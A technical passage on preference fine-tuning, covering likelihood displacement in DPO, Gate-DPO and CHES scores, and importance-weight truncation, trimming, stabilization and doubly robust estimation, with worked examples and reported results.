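Mouiche and Bahi's method, Gate-DPO, is a more direct test of whether rare rejected responses do the damage. It multiplies the rejected response's term in the DPO loss by a gate

$$g = \sigma\big(50\,(s - 0.10)\big)$$

where $s$ is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities. The gate is 0.99 at $s = 0.2$, 0.5 at $s = 0.1$ and 0.007 as $s$ approaches zero, so training mostly stops pushing down a response once it is very unlikely. The weaker rejected term also keeps $\Delta$ from growing as fast, which leaves the chosen response with a larger gradient for longer.

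They trained Pythia-410M on about 5,000 pairs from Anthropic-HH, a public set of conversations rated for helpfulness and harmlessness, and compared Gate-DPO with several other methods. Two of these limit how far a pair can separate: IPO aims for a fixed gap between the responses, and Cal-DPO also pulls each response's log-ratio toward a fixed target. DPO-Shift weakens the rejected term equally for all pairs. Extended fine-tuning, which Ren and Sutherland proposed, adds more supervised training before DPO. The table gives average changes in log-probability, with the margin being the increase in the gap between chosen and rejected responses:

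| Method | Margin | Chosen responses | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| Extended fine-tuning, then DPO | 8.86 | −12.20 | −20.27 |
| DPO-Shift | 14.81 | −10.60 | −25.07 |
| IPO | 8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | 7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gate-DPO | 8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |

DPO had nearly the largest margin but made even the chosen responses much less likely. In a 100-token response, a log-probability drop of 11.90 makes the average token about 11% less likely. The log-probability of the model's most likely output rose by 5.85, as expected from the squeezing effect. Gate-DPO reversed the fall in the likelihood of chosen responses and nearly eliminated the fall for unrelated ones, but had a smaller margin.

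The smaller margin doesn't explain the whole improvement, because IPO had the same margin and larger falls. But IPO and Cal-DPO achieved most of the improvement without adjusting for how likely the rejected response was. Limiting how far apart the two responses in any pair can move may therefore matter more than singling out pairs with rare rejected responses.

The drop of 27.55 in the log-probability of unrelated responses is also less alarming than it looks. These responses include scrambled sentences and strings of random words, which should be unlikely under a good model. Such text has almost no probability to begin with, so lowering it further moves practically none to other responses. The drop does show that training against rejected responses also lowers the probability of text that has little in common with them.

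The size of the effect is uncertain. In a separate analysis of the gate's settings, with the same model and amount of training, DPO lowered chosen responses by only 4.84 and Gate-DPO raised them by 3.50. The effect also depends heavily on the model. On the same conversations, DPO lowered chosen responses by 6.24 in Qwen1.5-7B but by only 0.06 in LLaMA-7B. None of these models wrote the conversations, so off-policy data isn't enough to cause the problem. Judge models preferred answers from Gate-DPO and the other gated variants in 52% to 69% of comparisons, but each comparison used only 30 prompts, and the small models often repeated themselves.

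### When similarity is the problem

By 2024, researchers had noticed that DPO can make both responses in a pair less likely. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) found that the lost probability went to responses outside the dataset, and that the outcome depended on the model's capacity, its starting point and the data. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call the fall in the chosen response's probability *likelihood displacement* and attribute it mainly to similarity between the two responses.

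The first experiment reduced the problem to one prompt and one-token answers. Three models were briefly fine-tuned on the chosen answers, then trained to prefer one answer over another. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained the most probability. Long responses, conflicting examples and an unlikely chosen answer can't explain this result, since the experiment had none of them.

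Their explanation is based on how the model computes each token's logit, which is the inner product of a fixed vector for the token and a vector for the text so far, called the hidden embedding. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never". If the two vectors are similar, most of what they share cancels, and the remaining direction may favour "Yes". If each answer had its own independent logit, training on this pair could only make "No" more likely.

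For longer responses they derive the *centered hidden embedding similarity* (CHES) score. Let $H_w$ and $H_l$ be the sums of the hidden embeddings over all positions in the chosen and rejected responses. Then

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \|H_w\|^2$$

A high score means that the rejected response's embeddings point in the same direction as the chosen response's and are large relative to them. Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in a public dataset by this score and ran DPO on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The probability of the chosen responses fell more in groups with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring groups. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, didn't predict these drops.

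Displacement can have serious consequences even with on-policy data. Razin and colleagues had models generate two answers to each unsafe prompt, then used DPO to train them to favour refusals. In over 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals. Training lowered the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4% and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. When they trained only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, refusals increased instead. Refusals also didn't drop when they used pairs written by various other models and labelled by people. If off-policy data were the main cause, these pairs should have reduced refusals more than the model's own pairs did.

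### Telling rarity from similarity

The two explanations are compatible, and an approximation that Mouiche and Bahi derive shows how they fit together. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities, and $\theta$ the angle between them. One small DPO step changes the log-probability of the chosen response by an amount proportional to

$$\|g_w\|^2 - \|g_w\|\,\|g_l\|\cos\theta$$

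so the chosen response falls when $\|g_l\|\cos\theta > \|g_w\|$. Apart from its sign, this has the same form as the CHES score, with gradients in the place of summed embeddings. Similar responses have a large $\cos\theta$. But a cosine can't exceed 1, so if the two gradients are equally long, a step on the pair can't lower the chosen response, however similar the two are. The rejected response also has to have the longer gradient.

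Rarity can provide that extra length. If the chosen response's tokens have probability 0.8 and the rejected response's have 0.7, the rejected gradient is about 1.5 times as long as the chosen one for responses of equal length, and the chosen response's probability falls if the cosine is above 0.67. However rare the rejected response becomes, its gradient can't be more than about five times as long, since $1-\pi$ can't exceed 1. The chosen response's probability therefore won't fall if the cosine is below 0.2. A rare *chosen* response has a long gradient of its own, so pairing it with a likely rejected response should rarely cause displacement.

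Extra length can also come from additional tokens. Razin and colleagues found that in pairs with high CHES scores, the rejected response is often the longer one. A 300-token rejected response with token probabilities of 0.8 has the same total pull as a 200-token one with probabilities of 0.7. Researchers who don't control for response length could therefore mistake the effect of extra tokens for the effect of low token probabilities.

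Rarity may even have contributed to the one-token results. If "No" has a probability of 0.85, all other answers share the remaining 0.15, so "Never" must have been unlikely when DPO started. The CHES score doesn't account for rarity, because Razin and colleagues derived it by replacing the coefficients that depend on token probabilities with 1. They didn't test the responses' probabilities as a competing predictor.

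The on-policy refusals are harder to explain. When both answers were of the same type, choosing the preferred one at random gave similar results. With random labels, the approximation predicts that the chosen response's log-probability should rise at first, by an average proportional to $\tfrac12\|g_w-g_l\|^2$, so the fall must develop later. One likely reason is that DPO lowers the rejected response's probability, which lengthens its gradient while the chosen response's gradient shrinks. If so, starting with on-policy data only delays the problem, because training makes the rejected responses rare.

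Rarity is therefore the likely cause of a fall in the probability of chosen responses when the rejected responses are rarer, the two are of similar length and their CHES scores are not unusually high. Squeezing also requires a dominant alternative token at the positions where the rejected tokens are unlikely. Even then, a fair test would compare weakening the rejected term only for rare responses with weakening it equally for all of them. Gate-DPO's gate averaged between 0.62 and 0.68 over training, so a suitable control would multiply every rejected term by about 0.65. Among the methods that Mouiche and Bahi compared, DPO-Shift is the closest to this control. It did not stop the fall, which supports rarity as the cause only if DPO-Shift weakened the rejected terms by a similar amount.

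## What do truncation, trimming and stabilization cost?

Anyone who multiplies stored responses by the correcting weight $\pi/\mu$ has to deal with extreme weights. Statisticians have several remedies, but most either introduce some bias or implicitly change the population whose average is being estimated.

### Truncation

Truncation replaces every weight $w$ above a cap $c$ by $c$ itself, so the estimate becomes the average of $\min(w,c)\,f$. The uncapped estimate is right on average, so the bias is the average of whatever the cap removes:

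$$\text{bias} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[(w-c)_+\,f\big] = -\sum_{y:\,\pi(y)>c\,\mu(y)} \big(\pi(y)-c\,\mu(y)\big)\,f(y)$$

where $(w-c)_+$ is the part of the weight above the cap. For the variance, note that $\min(w,c)^2$ is never more than $c\,w$. Therefore

$$\text{variance} \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[\min(w,c)^2 f^2\big] \;\le\; \frac{c}{n}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[w f^2\big] = \frac{c}{n}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[f^2\big]$$

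With a cap, the variance is finite whenever $f^2$ has a finite average under the policy.

Truncation is also exactly equivalent to changing the target. The capped estimate averages $f$ over $\min(\pi, c\mu)$, so no response can count for more than $c$ times its share of the data. In the example with responses A, B and C, a cap of 4 lowers A's contribution from 0.9 to 0.4 and leaves the others alone. After rescaling, the target is 80% A, 20% B and 0.02% C, compared with 90%, 10% and 0.01% under the policy. The effective sample size of the 10,000 stored responses rises only from about 1,230 to 1,540. The rescaling is needed because the capped weights average 0.5, so without it a quantity that equals 1 for every response would be estimated as 0.5.

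*Truncated Importance Sampling* (Ionides, 2008) recommends a cap that grows with the square root of the sample size, which is $c=\sqrt n$ for weights that average 1. A batch of 64 would have a cap of 8. The earlier response with a weight of 50 makes up 5% of the policy's responses. When a batch contains it once, the cap reduces its contribution from about 16 times what it should be to 2.5 times. But most batches don't contain it, so on average it counts for 0.8% instead of 5%.

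The square-root cap is a compromise that is safe across cases. Its bias always disappears eventually, and its error shrinks at the usual rate when the variance is finite. With heavier tails, though, it is lower than the best cap. If the proportion of weights above $x$ falls like $x^{-\gamma_0}$, with $\gamma_0$ below 2, the cap that best balances bias against variance in Ionides's worst-case analysis grows like $n^{1/\gamma_0}$. Heavier tails therefore require a higher cap, because more of the average sits in the tail. With $\gamma_0=1.5$, the best cap grows like $n^{2/3}$, and halving the error takes eight times as much data, the same as without any cap. With the square-root cap, it takes sixteen times as much. Ionides also proves that the capped estimate is approximately normal if $f$ is bounded. But with heavy tails the normal curve is centred on a biased value, and the bias shrinks more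 slowly than the spread, so an ordinary confidence interval can still miss the true value.

For language models, the share of total weight that a cap removes depends largely on response length. The following figures keep the earlier assumption that the log ratio has a standard deviation of 0.1 per token. With 10,000 stored responses of 200 tokens each, a cap of 100 removes 0.17% of the total weight and only reduces the mean squared weight from 7.4 to 6.8. At 1,000 tokens, the same cap reduces the mean squared weight from 22,000 to 23 but removes 43% of the total weight. Even with a million 1,000-token responses and a cap of 1,000, the loss would still be 19%.

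One can also let the data choose the cap. Ionides estimates the mean squared error at each possible cap and picks the smallest. The estimate is

$$\hat b^2 - \widehat{\mathrm{var}}(\hat b) + \hat V$$

where $\hat b$ is the sample average of what the cap removes and $\hat V$ is the estimated variance of the capped average. The middle term is there because squaring a noisy estimate of the bias makes it too large on average. In a test where the target was a normal distribution and the data came from a narrower one, this choice and the square-root cap both came close to the best possible cap. The weak point is $\hat b$, which misleads in the same way as the computed effective sample size when the sample lacks the largest weights.

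*Robust Importance Sampling with Adaptive Winsorization* (2018) caps the product $wf$ instead of the weight, using an adaptive threshold with finite-sample guarantees. Ionides prefers to cap only the weight, because extreme values of $f$ may be a real part of the average. When $f$ is a gradient, capping the product limits how far any one example can move the model, whether the product is large because of the weight or the gradient.

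Bembom and van der Laan (2008), in *Data-adaptive selection of the truncation level for Inverse-Probability-of-Treatment-Weighted estimators*, also choose the cap from the data. In one medical application they estimated a 7% gain in efficiency, which was enough to make a non-significant finding significant. Because such a small gain can change a conclusion, the cap should not be chosen by someone who has already seen the results. Showing results for several caps side by side is safer. Cole and Hernán (2008), in *Constructing Inverse Probability Weights for Marginal Structural Models*, did this for a study of HIV treatment, tabulating the estimate and its standard error as they truncated the weights at percentiles closer and closer to the median. The standard errors shrank, but the estimate moved toward the uncorrected one, which it reaches at the median because all weights are then equal.

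Truncation can even reduce bias if the weights were wrong. Lee, Lessler and Stuart (2011), in *Weight Trimming and Propensity Score Weighting*, simulated medical studies of 500 people and lowered all weights above a chosen percentile to that percentile, which they call trimming. They estimated each person's chance of treatment by logistic regression or by methods built on decision trees. In the hardest scenario, where the true chances depended on interactions that the regression left out, capping at the 87th percentile cut the bias from 30.3% of the true effect to 6.5%, and the standard error from 0.102 to 0.080. Capping at much lower percentiles raised the bias again.

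Large weights alone don't explain the 30.3%. When the regression had the right form, the bias was small without any cap, even though the largest weight was 119.5, compared with 98.3 in the hardest scenario. Boosted trees produced far fewer extreme weights and gained nothing from truncation in any scenario. Lee and colleagues conclude that analysts should improve the model behind the weights before capping them. Someone who trains on another language model's output and can compute $\mu$ exactly should therefore not expect truncation to reduce bias, though it might for someone who has to guess $\mu$ for answers written by people.

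In preference data, each pair's weight is the product of two ratios, so capping the product and capping each ratio can give different results. A pair with ratios of 20 and 0.05 has a weight of 1. A cap of 4 on the product leaves that weight unchanged, but a cap of 4 on each ratio reduces it to 0.2. Under either method, a capped pair still counts, but for less than it would in on-policy training. The pairs that reach the cap compare responses that the policy writes often but the dataset seldom contains, so the new target under-represents the judge's preferences among the policy's common responses. The cap has no effect on a response like C, whose correcting weight is tiny.

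### Trimming

Trimming drops observations with extreme weights altogether. If the council in the survey decided that a weight of 10 was too large and threw out all the renters' forms, it would get a fairly precise answer of 40%, which is correct for homeowners. As an estimate for the whole town it is 20 points too low. In general, if a share $q$ of the population remains,

$$\text{bias} = (1-q)\,\big(\text{average among those kept} - \text{average among those dropped}\big)$$

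and no amount of data from the people who remain will reveal how large the difference is.

Crump, Hotz and colleagues (2006), in *Moving the Goalposts*, accept the change of population openly and ask which subgroup allows the most precise estimate. They consider studies that compare treated with untreated people, where $e$ is a person's chance of treatment given their characteristics. If outcomes are equally noisy for everyone, each person adds an amount proportional to

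$$k = \frac{1}{e\,(1-e)}$$

to a sum, and the variance of the estimated average effect is that sum divided by the square of the number of people. Dropping someone shrinks the sum but also shrinks the number of people, and because the number enters squared, the trade is worthwhile only if the person's $k$ is more than about twice the average. Crump and colleagues prove that the best subgroup consists of everyone whose $k$ is at most twice the average among those kept. The value of $k$ is 4 for a person with an even chance of treatment, 11 at $e=0.1$ and 101 at $e=0.01$.

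The best cutoff depends on the study, but Crump, Hotz and colleagues (2009), in *Dealing with Limited Overlap in Estimation of Average Treatment Effects*, suggest, as a rule of thumb, discarding everyone whose estimated $e$ is below 0.1 or above 0.9. In the 2006 version's calculations for various bell-shaped, flat and U-shaped distributions of $e$, the variance under this rule was never more than 4% higher than under the best cutoff.

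Their example is the job-training programme from the 1970s, this time with a comparison group of 2,490 people. The trainees had earned about \$1,500 in the year before the programme, and the comparison group about \$19,000. The best cutoff kept 312 of the 2,675 people, and by their calculation the variance was 160,000 times smaller than for the whole sample. Most of the people dropped were survey members who would never have been candidates for training, but the cutoff also dropped 56 of the 185 trainees. The estimate for the remaining subgroup was negative, whereas the randomized experiment had found a gain for the trainees. The standard errors were too large to conclude much from the sign, and the two results describe different groups of people.

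Crump and colleagues use a separate rule when the question is only about the treated. This case is closer to off-policy correction because it reweights one group to resemble another. The rule drops people only at the high end of $e$, above 0.73 in the job-training data, because the survey contains almost nobody like them. The people dropped look most like typical trainees, so they are probably the ones the programme was designed for.

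Liu and colleagues add that phasing out the threshold as the sample grows removes the bias only when poor overlap is due to chance, not when it is structural. They also show how close truncation is to trimming. When analysts replace every $e$ below 0.1 with 0.1, each person with $e=0.02$ counts as a fifth of a person in the implied target population, whereas trimming would exclude them. Liu and colleagues nonetheless list the overall population as the target of truncation, which is true only in the sense that nobody is excluded entirely.

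The effect of trimming stored pairs depends greatly on which end is trimmed. Discarding the pairs with the largest correcting weights removes comparisons among responses that are likely under the policy but rare in the data, so the average no longer covers part of what the model actually produces. Discarding pairs that are very unlikely under the policy removes what other writers contributed. In the three-response example, dropping every pair that contains C would remove three quarters of the pairs. If C is the best response, as in the earlier example with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, those pairs are the only evidence that it is. Applying the same filter to answers in a dialect or professional style that the model seldom produces would remove the preferences of whoever judged them.

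### Stabilization

The simplest way to stabilize weights is to change their numerator. *Propensity Score Methods in Health Technology Assessment* describes this for a single treatment, where a treated person's weight changes from $1/e$ to the overall proportion treated divided by $e$. This shrinks every weight in the treated group by the same factor, so a weighted average normalized by the group's total weight stays the same.

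The numerator becomes more useful when treatment continues over time. Robins, Hernan and Brumback (2000), in *Marginal Structural Models and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, introduced a class of models for patients whose treatment changes in response to their health, while their health in turn depends on earlier treatment. The weight is then a product over visits. *Impact of Near‐Positivity Violations on IPTW‐Estimated Marginal Structural Survival Models* gives the stabilized form, which in simplified notation is

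$$\prod_{k} \frac{P(A_k \mid \text{earlier treatment})}{P(A_k \mid \text{earlier treatment and health})}$$

where $A_k$ is the treatment at visit $k$. If a patient's chance of staying on treatment at each of ten visits is 0.8 given their health, and 0.9 given only their earlier treatment, the weight is 3.2 with the numerator and 9.3 without it. The numerator cancels whatever part of the small probability has nothing to do with health.

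Stabilization does no harm if the model of how treatment affects the outcome is correct. If it is wrong, the numerator influences which treatment histories the model fits best, much as the mix of preference pairs influences which pairs a policy fits best when it can't fit them all. The numerator $\pi$ in the correcting weight $\pi/\mu$ plays a similar role, but it also defines the target, so one can't choose it freely to make the weights smaller.

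Another kind of stabilization divides by the sum of the weights:

$$\hat I = \frac{\sum_i w_i f_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

In the town survey, imagine that 60 renters happen to reply instead of 50, with 48 of them in favour. The original weighted count is $48\times10 + 100\times2 = 680$, or 68% of the 1,000 residents. But the weights now add up to 1,100, and 680 out of 1,100 is 61.8%, much closer to the true 60%. The extra renters inflate the top and the bottom of the fraction together, so most of the error cancels. For large samples,

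$$\text{bias} \approx -\frac1n\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[w^2(f-I)\big], \qquad \text{variance} \approx \frac1n\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[w^2(f-I)^2\big]$$

where $I$ is the true average. The bias shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, faster than the standard error, so it seldom matters in a large sample. The variance now depends on how far $f$ lies from its average instead of from zero. This helps a lot with opinions that are mostly in favour, and very little with gradients whose average is already near zero.

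Dividing the weights by their sum doesn't make them more equal. It multiplies them all by the same number, so the effective sample size doesn't change. If one weight is far larger than the rest combined, the estimate is practically the value of $f$ for that one observation. The estimate can't leave the range of the observed values, which rules out absurd results, but it may be no more informative than a single observation. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* therefore treats changing the largest weights as a separate step, before dividing all the weights by their new sum.

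In training, the sum usually runs over a small batch. Suppose the response with a weight of 50 appears in a batch of 64, where the other 63 weights average about 0.95. It supplies 45% of the update after normalization, compared with 78% before. With a weight of 5,000 it would supply 99%, and the model would in effect train on a single response. The response with a weight of 50 is absent from most batches, and normalization limits its share when it does appear, so it averages about 2.9% of the updates instead of the intended 5%. The bias grows as the batch shrinks. With a batch of one, the normalized weight is always 1, so there is no correction.

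Normalizing over a batch of pairs also makes each pair's influence depend on unrelated prompts. A pair about tax law can lose half its influence because a pair about poetry in the same batch has a large weight. Over many batches, the pairs with large correcting weights again lose the most influence, but on any particular step, the preferences in pairs with smaller weights hardly count.

### Overlap weights

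Trimming needs a threshold, so it drops a person just outside the cutoff but keeps someone just inside at full weight. *Balancing Covariates via Propensity Score Weighting* (2014) objects that a cutoff of 0.1 removed 90% of the sample in one of Crump and colleagues' examples, and that it will also discard much of the sample whenever one group is much larger than the other. It proposes *overlap weights*, which weight each person by their probability of having been in the opposite group: $1-e$ for the treated and $e$ for the untreated. These weights always lie between 0 and 1. A treated person with $e=0.01$ gets a weight of 0.99, whereas inverse probability weighting would give 100.

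The implied target counts people in proportion to $e(1-e)$, so it consists mainly of those who could easily have ended up in either group. Crump and colleagues had earlier derived the same formula as the weighting that minimizes the variance when outcomes are equally noisy. In a study where half of the people have $e=0.5$ and half have $e=0.01$, the variance is about 6.8 times smaller than for the average effect over everyone, but the people with $e=0.01$ make up only 3.8% of the target. *Addressing Extreme Propensity Scores via the Overlap Weights* presents the method as a continuous alternative to trimming because influence fades gradually toward the tails, but people in the tails still lose nearly all of their influence.

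The same idea can be applied to stored responses by giving each one a weight of $\pi/(\pi+\mu)$, the probability that it came from the policy in an equal mix of responses from both sources. No weight can exceed 1. In the three-response example, the weights are 0.9 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.0002 for C, which give a target of 53% A, 47% B and 0.06% C. This target differs from both the policy's distribution and the data's. It concentrates on responses that are plausible under both sources and mostly leaves out those peculiar to one, including the policy's characteristic faults and any unusually good answers from the other source.

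### Doubly robust estimation

The remaining approach keeps the original target and tries to give the extreme weights less to multiply. It adds a second model, which predicts the outcome. Write $m(x)$ for the predicted answer of a person with characteristics $x$, $\hat e(x)$ for their estimated probability of replying, and $R$ for whether they did reply (1 or 0). The doubly robust estimate for a survey of $N$ people is

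$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\left[m(x_i) + \frac{R_i}{\hat e(x_i)}\,\big(y_i - m(x_i)\big)\right]$$

The estimator predicts everyone's answer, then corrects the predictions using the weighted errors among those who replied. A weight of 100 does little harm if it multiplies an error of 0.01. Crump and colleagues' formula for each person's influence on an efficient estimate of a treatment effect has the same structure, with one correction for each group.

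The name comes from the bias. Let $m^*$ and $e$ be the true average answer and the true probability of replying for people with given characteristics. Averaging the formula over who replies, and treating both models as fixed, leaves

$$\text{bias} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{e}{\hat e} - 1\right)\big(m^* - m\big)\right]$$

If either model is correct, one of the two factors is zero everywhere, so the bias is zero. If both are slightly wrong, the product of their small errors is smaller than either error.

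That reassurance fails when $\hat e$ is close to zero, because a small absolute error can then be a large relative one. For example, suppose a group's true chance of replying is 5% and its predicted support is 5 points too low. If the analyst estimates the chance as 10%, the bias is $-2.5$ points, half of what the prediction alone would give. If the estimate is 1%, the bias is $(5-1)\times5 = +20$ points, four times as large as the prediction's error and in the opposite direction. The weighted correction gives a larger bias than the predictions alone whenever $\hat e$ is less than half of $e$.

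Kang and Schafer (2007), in *Demystifying Double Robustness*, simulated a survey in which both models looked reasonable but were somewhat wrong. None of the doubly robust estimators they tried beat plain regression, and those exposed to a few very large weights did much worse. Robins, Sued and colleagues (2007) replied that regression had done well because of the particular example. When they swapped the observed and missing outcomes, regression lost its advantage. They also proposed doubly robust estimators whose estimates can't fall outside the range of possible outcomes, which limits the damage from large weights. The arithmetic above still applies to both papers. When both models are wrong and some weights are extreme, combining the models isn't guaranteed to help, and the data may not show which one to trust.

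The counterpart for preference data would use a reward model as $m$. The estimator would average the model's predictions over fresh samples from the policy, which need no labels, and then add the model's weighted errors on stored, labelled responses. This approach does not deliberately exclude anyone's preferences. But for responses that the policy gives and the dataset lacks altogether, there are no errors to add, so the estimate relies on the reward model's predictions alone.

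## What happens when DPO is reweighted toward likely responses?

The exact correcting weight for a stored pair is the product of $\pi/\mu$ for its two responses. Hardly anyone multiplies the DPO loss by this exact weight, because the mean squared weights of the two responses multiply. In the earlier example, where the log ratio has a standard deviation of 0.1 per token, 10,000 stored responses of 200 tokens were worth about 1,350 fresh ones, but 10,000 stored pairs would be worth only about 180 fresh pairs. In addition, nobody can compute $\mu$ for much public preference data. The methods in use therefore drop or replace the denominator, or flatten or cap the ratio.

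### Weighting by the policy's own probability

Weighted Preference Optimization (WPO), proposed by Zhou and colleagues, drops the denominator. They derive it by imagining that pairs are sampled from the current policy and kept only if they are in the dataset, where a label is available. WPO therefore multiplies each pair's loss by the policy's probabilities of the two responses and treats both probabilities as constants when computing the gradient.

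The raw probabilities of long responses are far too small and uneven to use as factors, so WPO uses the geometric mean of each response's token probabilities. Responses that average 0.8 and 0.7 per token get factors of 0.8 and 0.7, whatever their length. WPO has no cap, and it has little need for one when the factors are this similar.

The geometric mean gives unequal factors even to a model's own responses, because the model is less certain on some prompts than on others. If every position in a long response had the probabilities from the earlier "The film was" example (70%, 20%, 5%, 4% and 1%), a response sampled from the model would get a factor of about 0.41, while a response to a prompt with only one sensible answer would get nearly 1. To reduce this difference, Zhou and colleagues divide each token's probability by $\sum_v \pi(v)^2$, the average probability of a token sampled at that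 position. In this example the sum is 0.534, which raises the factor to 0.76. Dividing by the most likely token's probability instead gives 0.58.

They tested WPO on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 63,000 pairs written by other models, and on a hybrid dataset that mixes the starting model's own responses with answers from GPT-4-turbo. The table gives length-adjusted win rates against GPT-4-turbo on AlpacaEval 2, averaged over five runs:

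| Model and data | DPO | WPO |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, other models' pairs | 20.6 | 24.4 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, other models' pairs | 28.2 | 33.8 |
| Mistral-7B, hybrid pairs | 37.9 | 42.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, hybrid pairs | 44.2 | 45.8 |

If WPO works by correcting a mismatch, it should help less when the data contains the model's own responses. That happened with Llama but not with Mistral. When Mistral was trained on other models' pairs, weighting by the unadjusted geometric mean gave a win rate of 22.0, and dividing by the most likely token's probability raised it to 23.0, so more than half of the gain depended on the adjustment. The same weights also raised the win rate of IPO, the loss that aims for a fixed gap, from 25.0 to 29.4. They barely helped SimPO, a loss without a reference model, which went from 21.5 to 21.9.

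### Why the denominator matters

The town survey shows why Ackermann and colleagues consider WPO's weight correct only for a uniform behaviour policy, one that gives every response the same probability. The council wants every resident to count equally, so its target distribution gives each of the 1,000 residents probability 0.001. Weighting the returned forms by that probability treats them all the same, which gives the plain average of 47% again. The bias arose because owners were five times as likely to reply, and only the denominator of the importance weight accounts for that. WPO's imagined sampling has the same problem, since it corrects the relative frequencies of the stored pairs, but which pairs are stored still depends on $\mu$.

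Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that assuming a uniform $\mu$ may be reasonable when the true one is unavailable. There was little alternative for UltraFeedback, which includes answers from GPT-4. In their own experiments, the starting model generated all the pairs, so they could compute the ratio. WPO beat DPO in three of six comparisons and lost in the other three, although they call its improvement consistent. This is a mild test of WPO, since the pairs were on-policy when training began.

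### Correcting the reward model instead

Their alternative, the reweighted reward model, does not use DPO. They trained policies with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm for this purpose, and retrained the reward model after every 100,000 training samples. They also began measuring the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the starting one, because they expected the new reward model to be accurate near the latest policy.

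A small demonstration used the raw weights, with points on a plane as actions. The reward model was a network with four hidden units, too small to fit the true reward everywhere, and the theory predicts a benefit in this situation. Ordinary PPO improved and then stagnated, while three rounds with the corrected reward model came close to the best possible policy.

For language models they flattened the weights drastically. If $w$ is a pair's correcting weight, the weight they used is

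$$\left(\frac{w}{0.9 + 0.1\,w}\right)^{0.001}$$

The fraction can't exceed 10, and the exponent brings it closer to 1, so the largest possible weight is 1.002. A pair that the policy has made $5\times10^{21}$ times less likely still gets a weight of 0.95.

On a task of summarizing Reddit posts, a large reward model supplied the labels and judged the results. Pythia-1B's summaries beat the human-written references 73.6% of the time after three rounds, compared with 62.9% for PPO, 47.0% for WPO and 43.7% for DPO. Qwen2.5-1.5B reached 89.6%, compared with 80.5% for PPO. On a chatbot task, the gains over PPO were only 3 or 4 points. With GPT-4.1 nano as both labeller and judge, the win rate on summaries was 70.4%, compared with 57.0% for PPO.

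The weights probably did not produce these gains. In a single-run comparison, PPO scored 59.6% and the full method 71.7%. Changing only the KL reference raised PPO to 67.5%, about two thirds of the improvement. The remaining third could come from retraining the reward model, regardless of the weights. Two reward models trained separately make somewhat different mistakes, so switching between them may stop the policy from exploiting one model's errors. Ackermann and colleagues don't report a control that retrains the reward model with every weight equal to 1. They did vary the exponent. Raising it from 0.001 to 0.03 lowers the weight of the pair discussed above from 0.95 to about 0.22, yet the win rate fell only from 74.3% to 72.2%.

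### Importance-sampled DPO

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, apply the ratio to DPO itself. They start from the DPO loss averaged over pairs that the policy writes and rewrite it as an average over pairs from the reference policy, which they take to be the source of the data. The label probability cancels as before, and the weight of a pair, with a cap $\epsilon$, is

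$$\min\!\left(\frac{\pi(y_w)\,\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)},\;\epsilon\right)$$

The preprint's version of this formula takes a maximum instead of a minimum, which would set a lower limit on the weights without capping the large ones. The published abstract describes clipping the ratio to a maximum value, which requires taking the minimum. Nguyen and colleagues' explanation of their results also depends on weights falling toward zero, which a lower limit would prevent.

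The margin in the DPO loss is $\Delta = a_w - a_l$, where $a_w$ and $a_l$ are the changes in the two log-probabilities since training began. The uncapped weight, $\exp(a_w + a_l)$, depends on their sum instead. The weight therefore measures how much more likely the pair as a whole has become, regardless of which response the policy now prefers.

The table below compares the three kinds of weight for pairs of 200-token responses written by the starting model. The WPO column uses the plain geometric mean, the importance-sampled column uses a cap of 2.7, and the last column gives the flattened ratio from the reward model.

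| Pair | WPO | Importance-sampled DPO | Flattened ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability 0.8, unchanged since the start | 0.64 | 1 | 1 |
| Average token probability 0.3, unchanged since the start | 0.09 | 1 | 1 |
| Began at 0.8; both log-probabilities up by 2 | 0.65 | 2.7 | 1.002 |
| Began at 0.8; chosen up by 5, rejected down by 10 | 0.62 | 0.007 | 0.995 |
| Began at 0.8; chosen down by 12, rejected down by 26 | 0.53 | $3\times10^{-17}$ | 0.96 |

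The second row matters when people or other models wrote the pairs. The reference model is used in place of the behaviour policy, so every pair starts with a weight of 1, however unlikely the model is to write it. In the example with responses A, B and C, C would still make up half of the training data at the first step. The weight corrects only for how far the policy has moved since training began, not for the original mismatch between the policy and the data.

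In the last two rows, the weight greatly reduces the pair's influence on training. In the fourth, the policy has simply learned the pair, yet the weight has dropped by a factor of about 150. The fifth resembles the falls in the probability of both responses that Mouiche and Bahi measured for DPO, and there the pair has almost no influence left. DPO's own coefficient falls much more slowly. With $\beta = 0.01$ and $\Delta = 15$, it is still at 93% of its starting value.

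### A brake that looks like a correction

The experiments support this where the KL constraint is weakest. Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B to summarize Reddit posts, training for two passes over the data. A larger reward model labelled the data and judged the results. At $\beta = 0.01$, all the methods except importance-sampled DPO and $\chi$-PO, which adds a chi-squared penalty, reached their best win rate after 30–40% of the data and then got worse as they drifted from the reference. Importance-sampled DPO kept improving or levelled off, and its drift stopped when the square root of the KL divergence was about 5.5. At $\beta = 0.1$, it moved further from the reference than the others but still achieved a better win rate.

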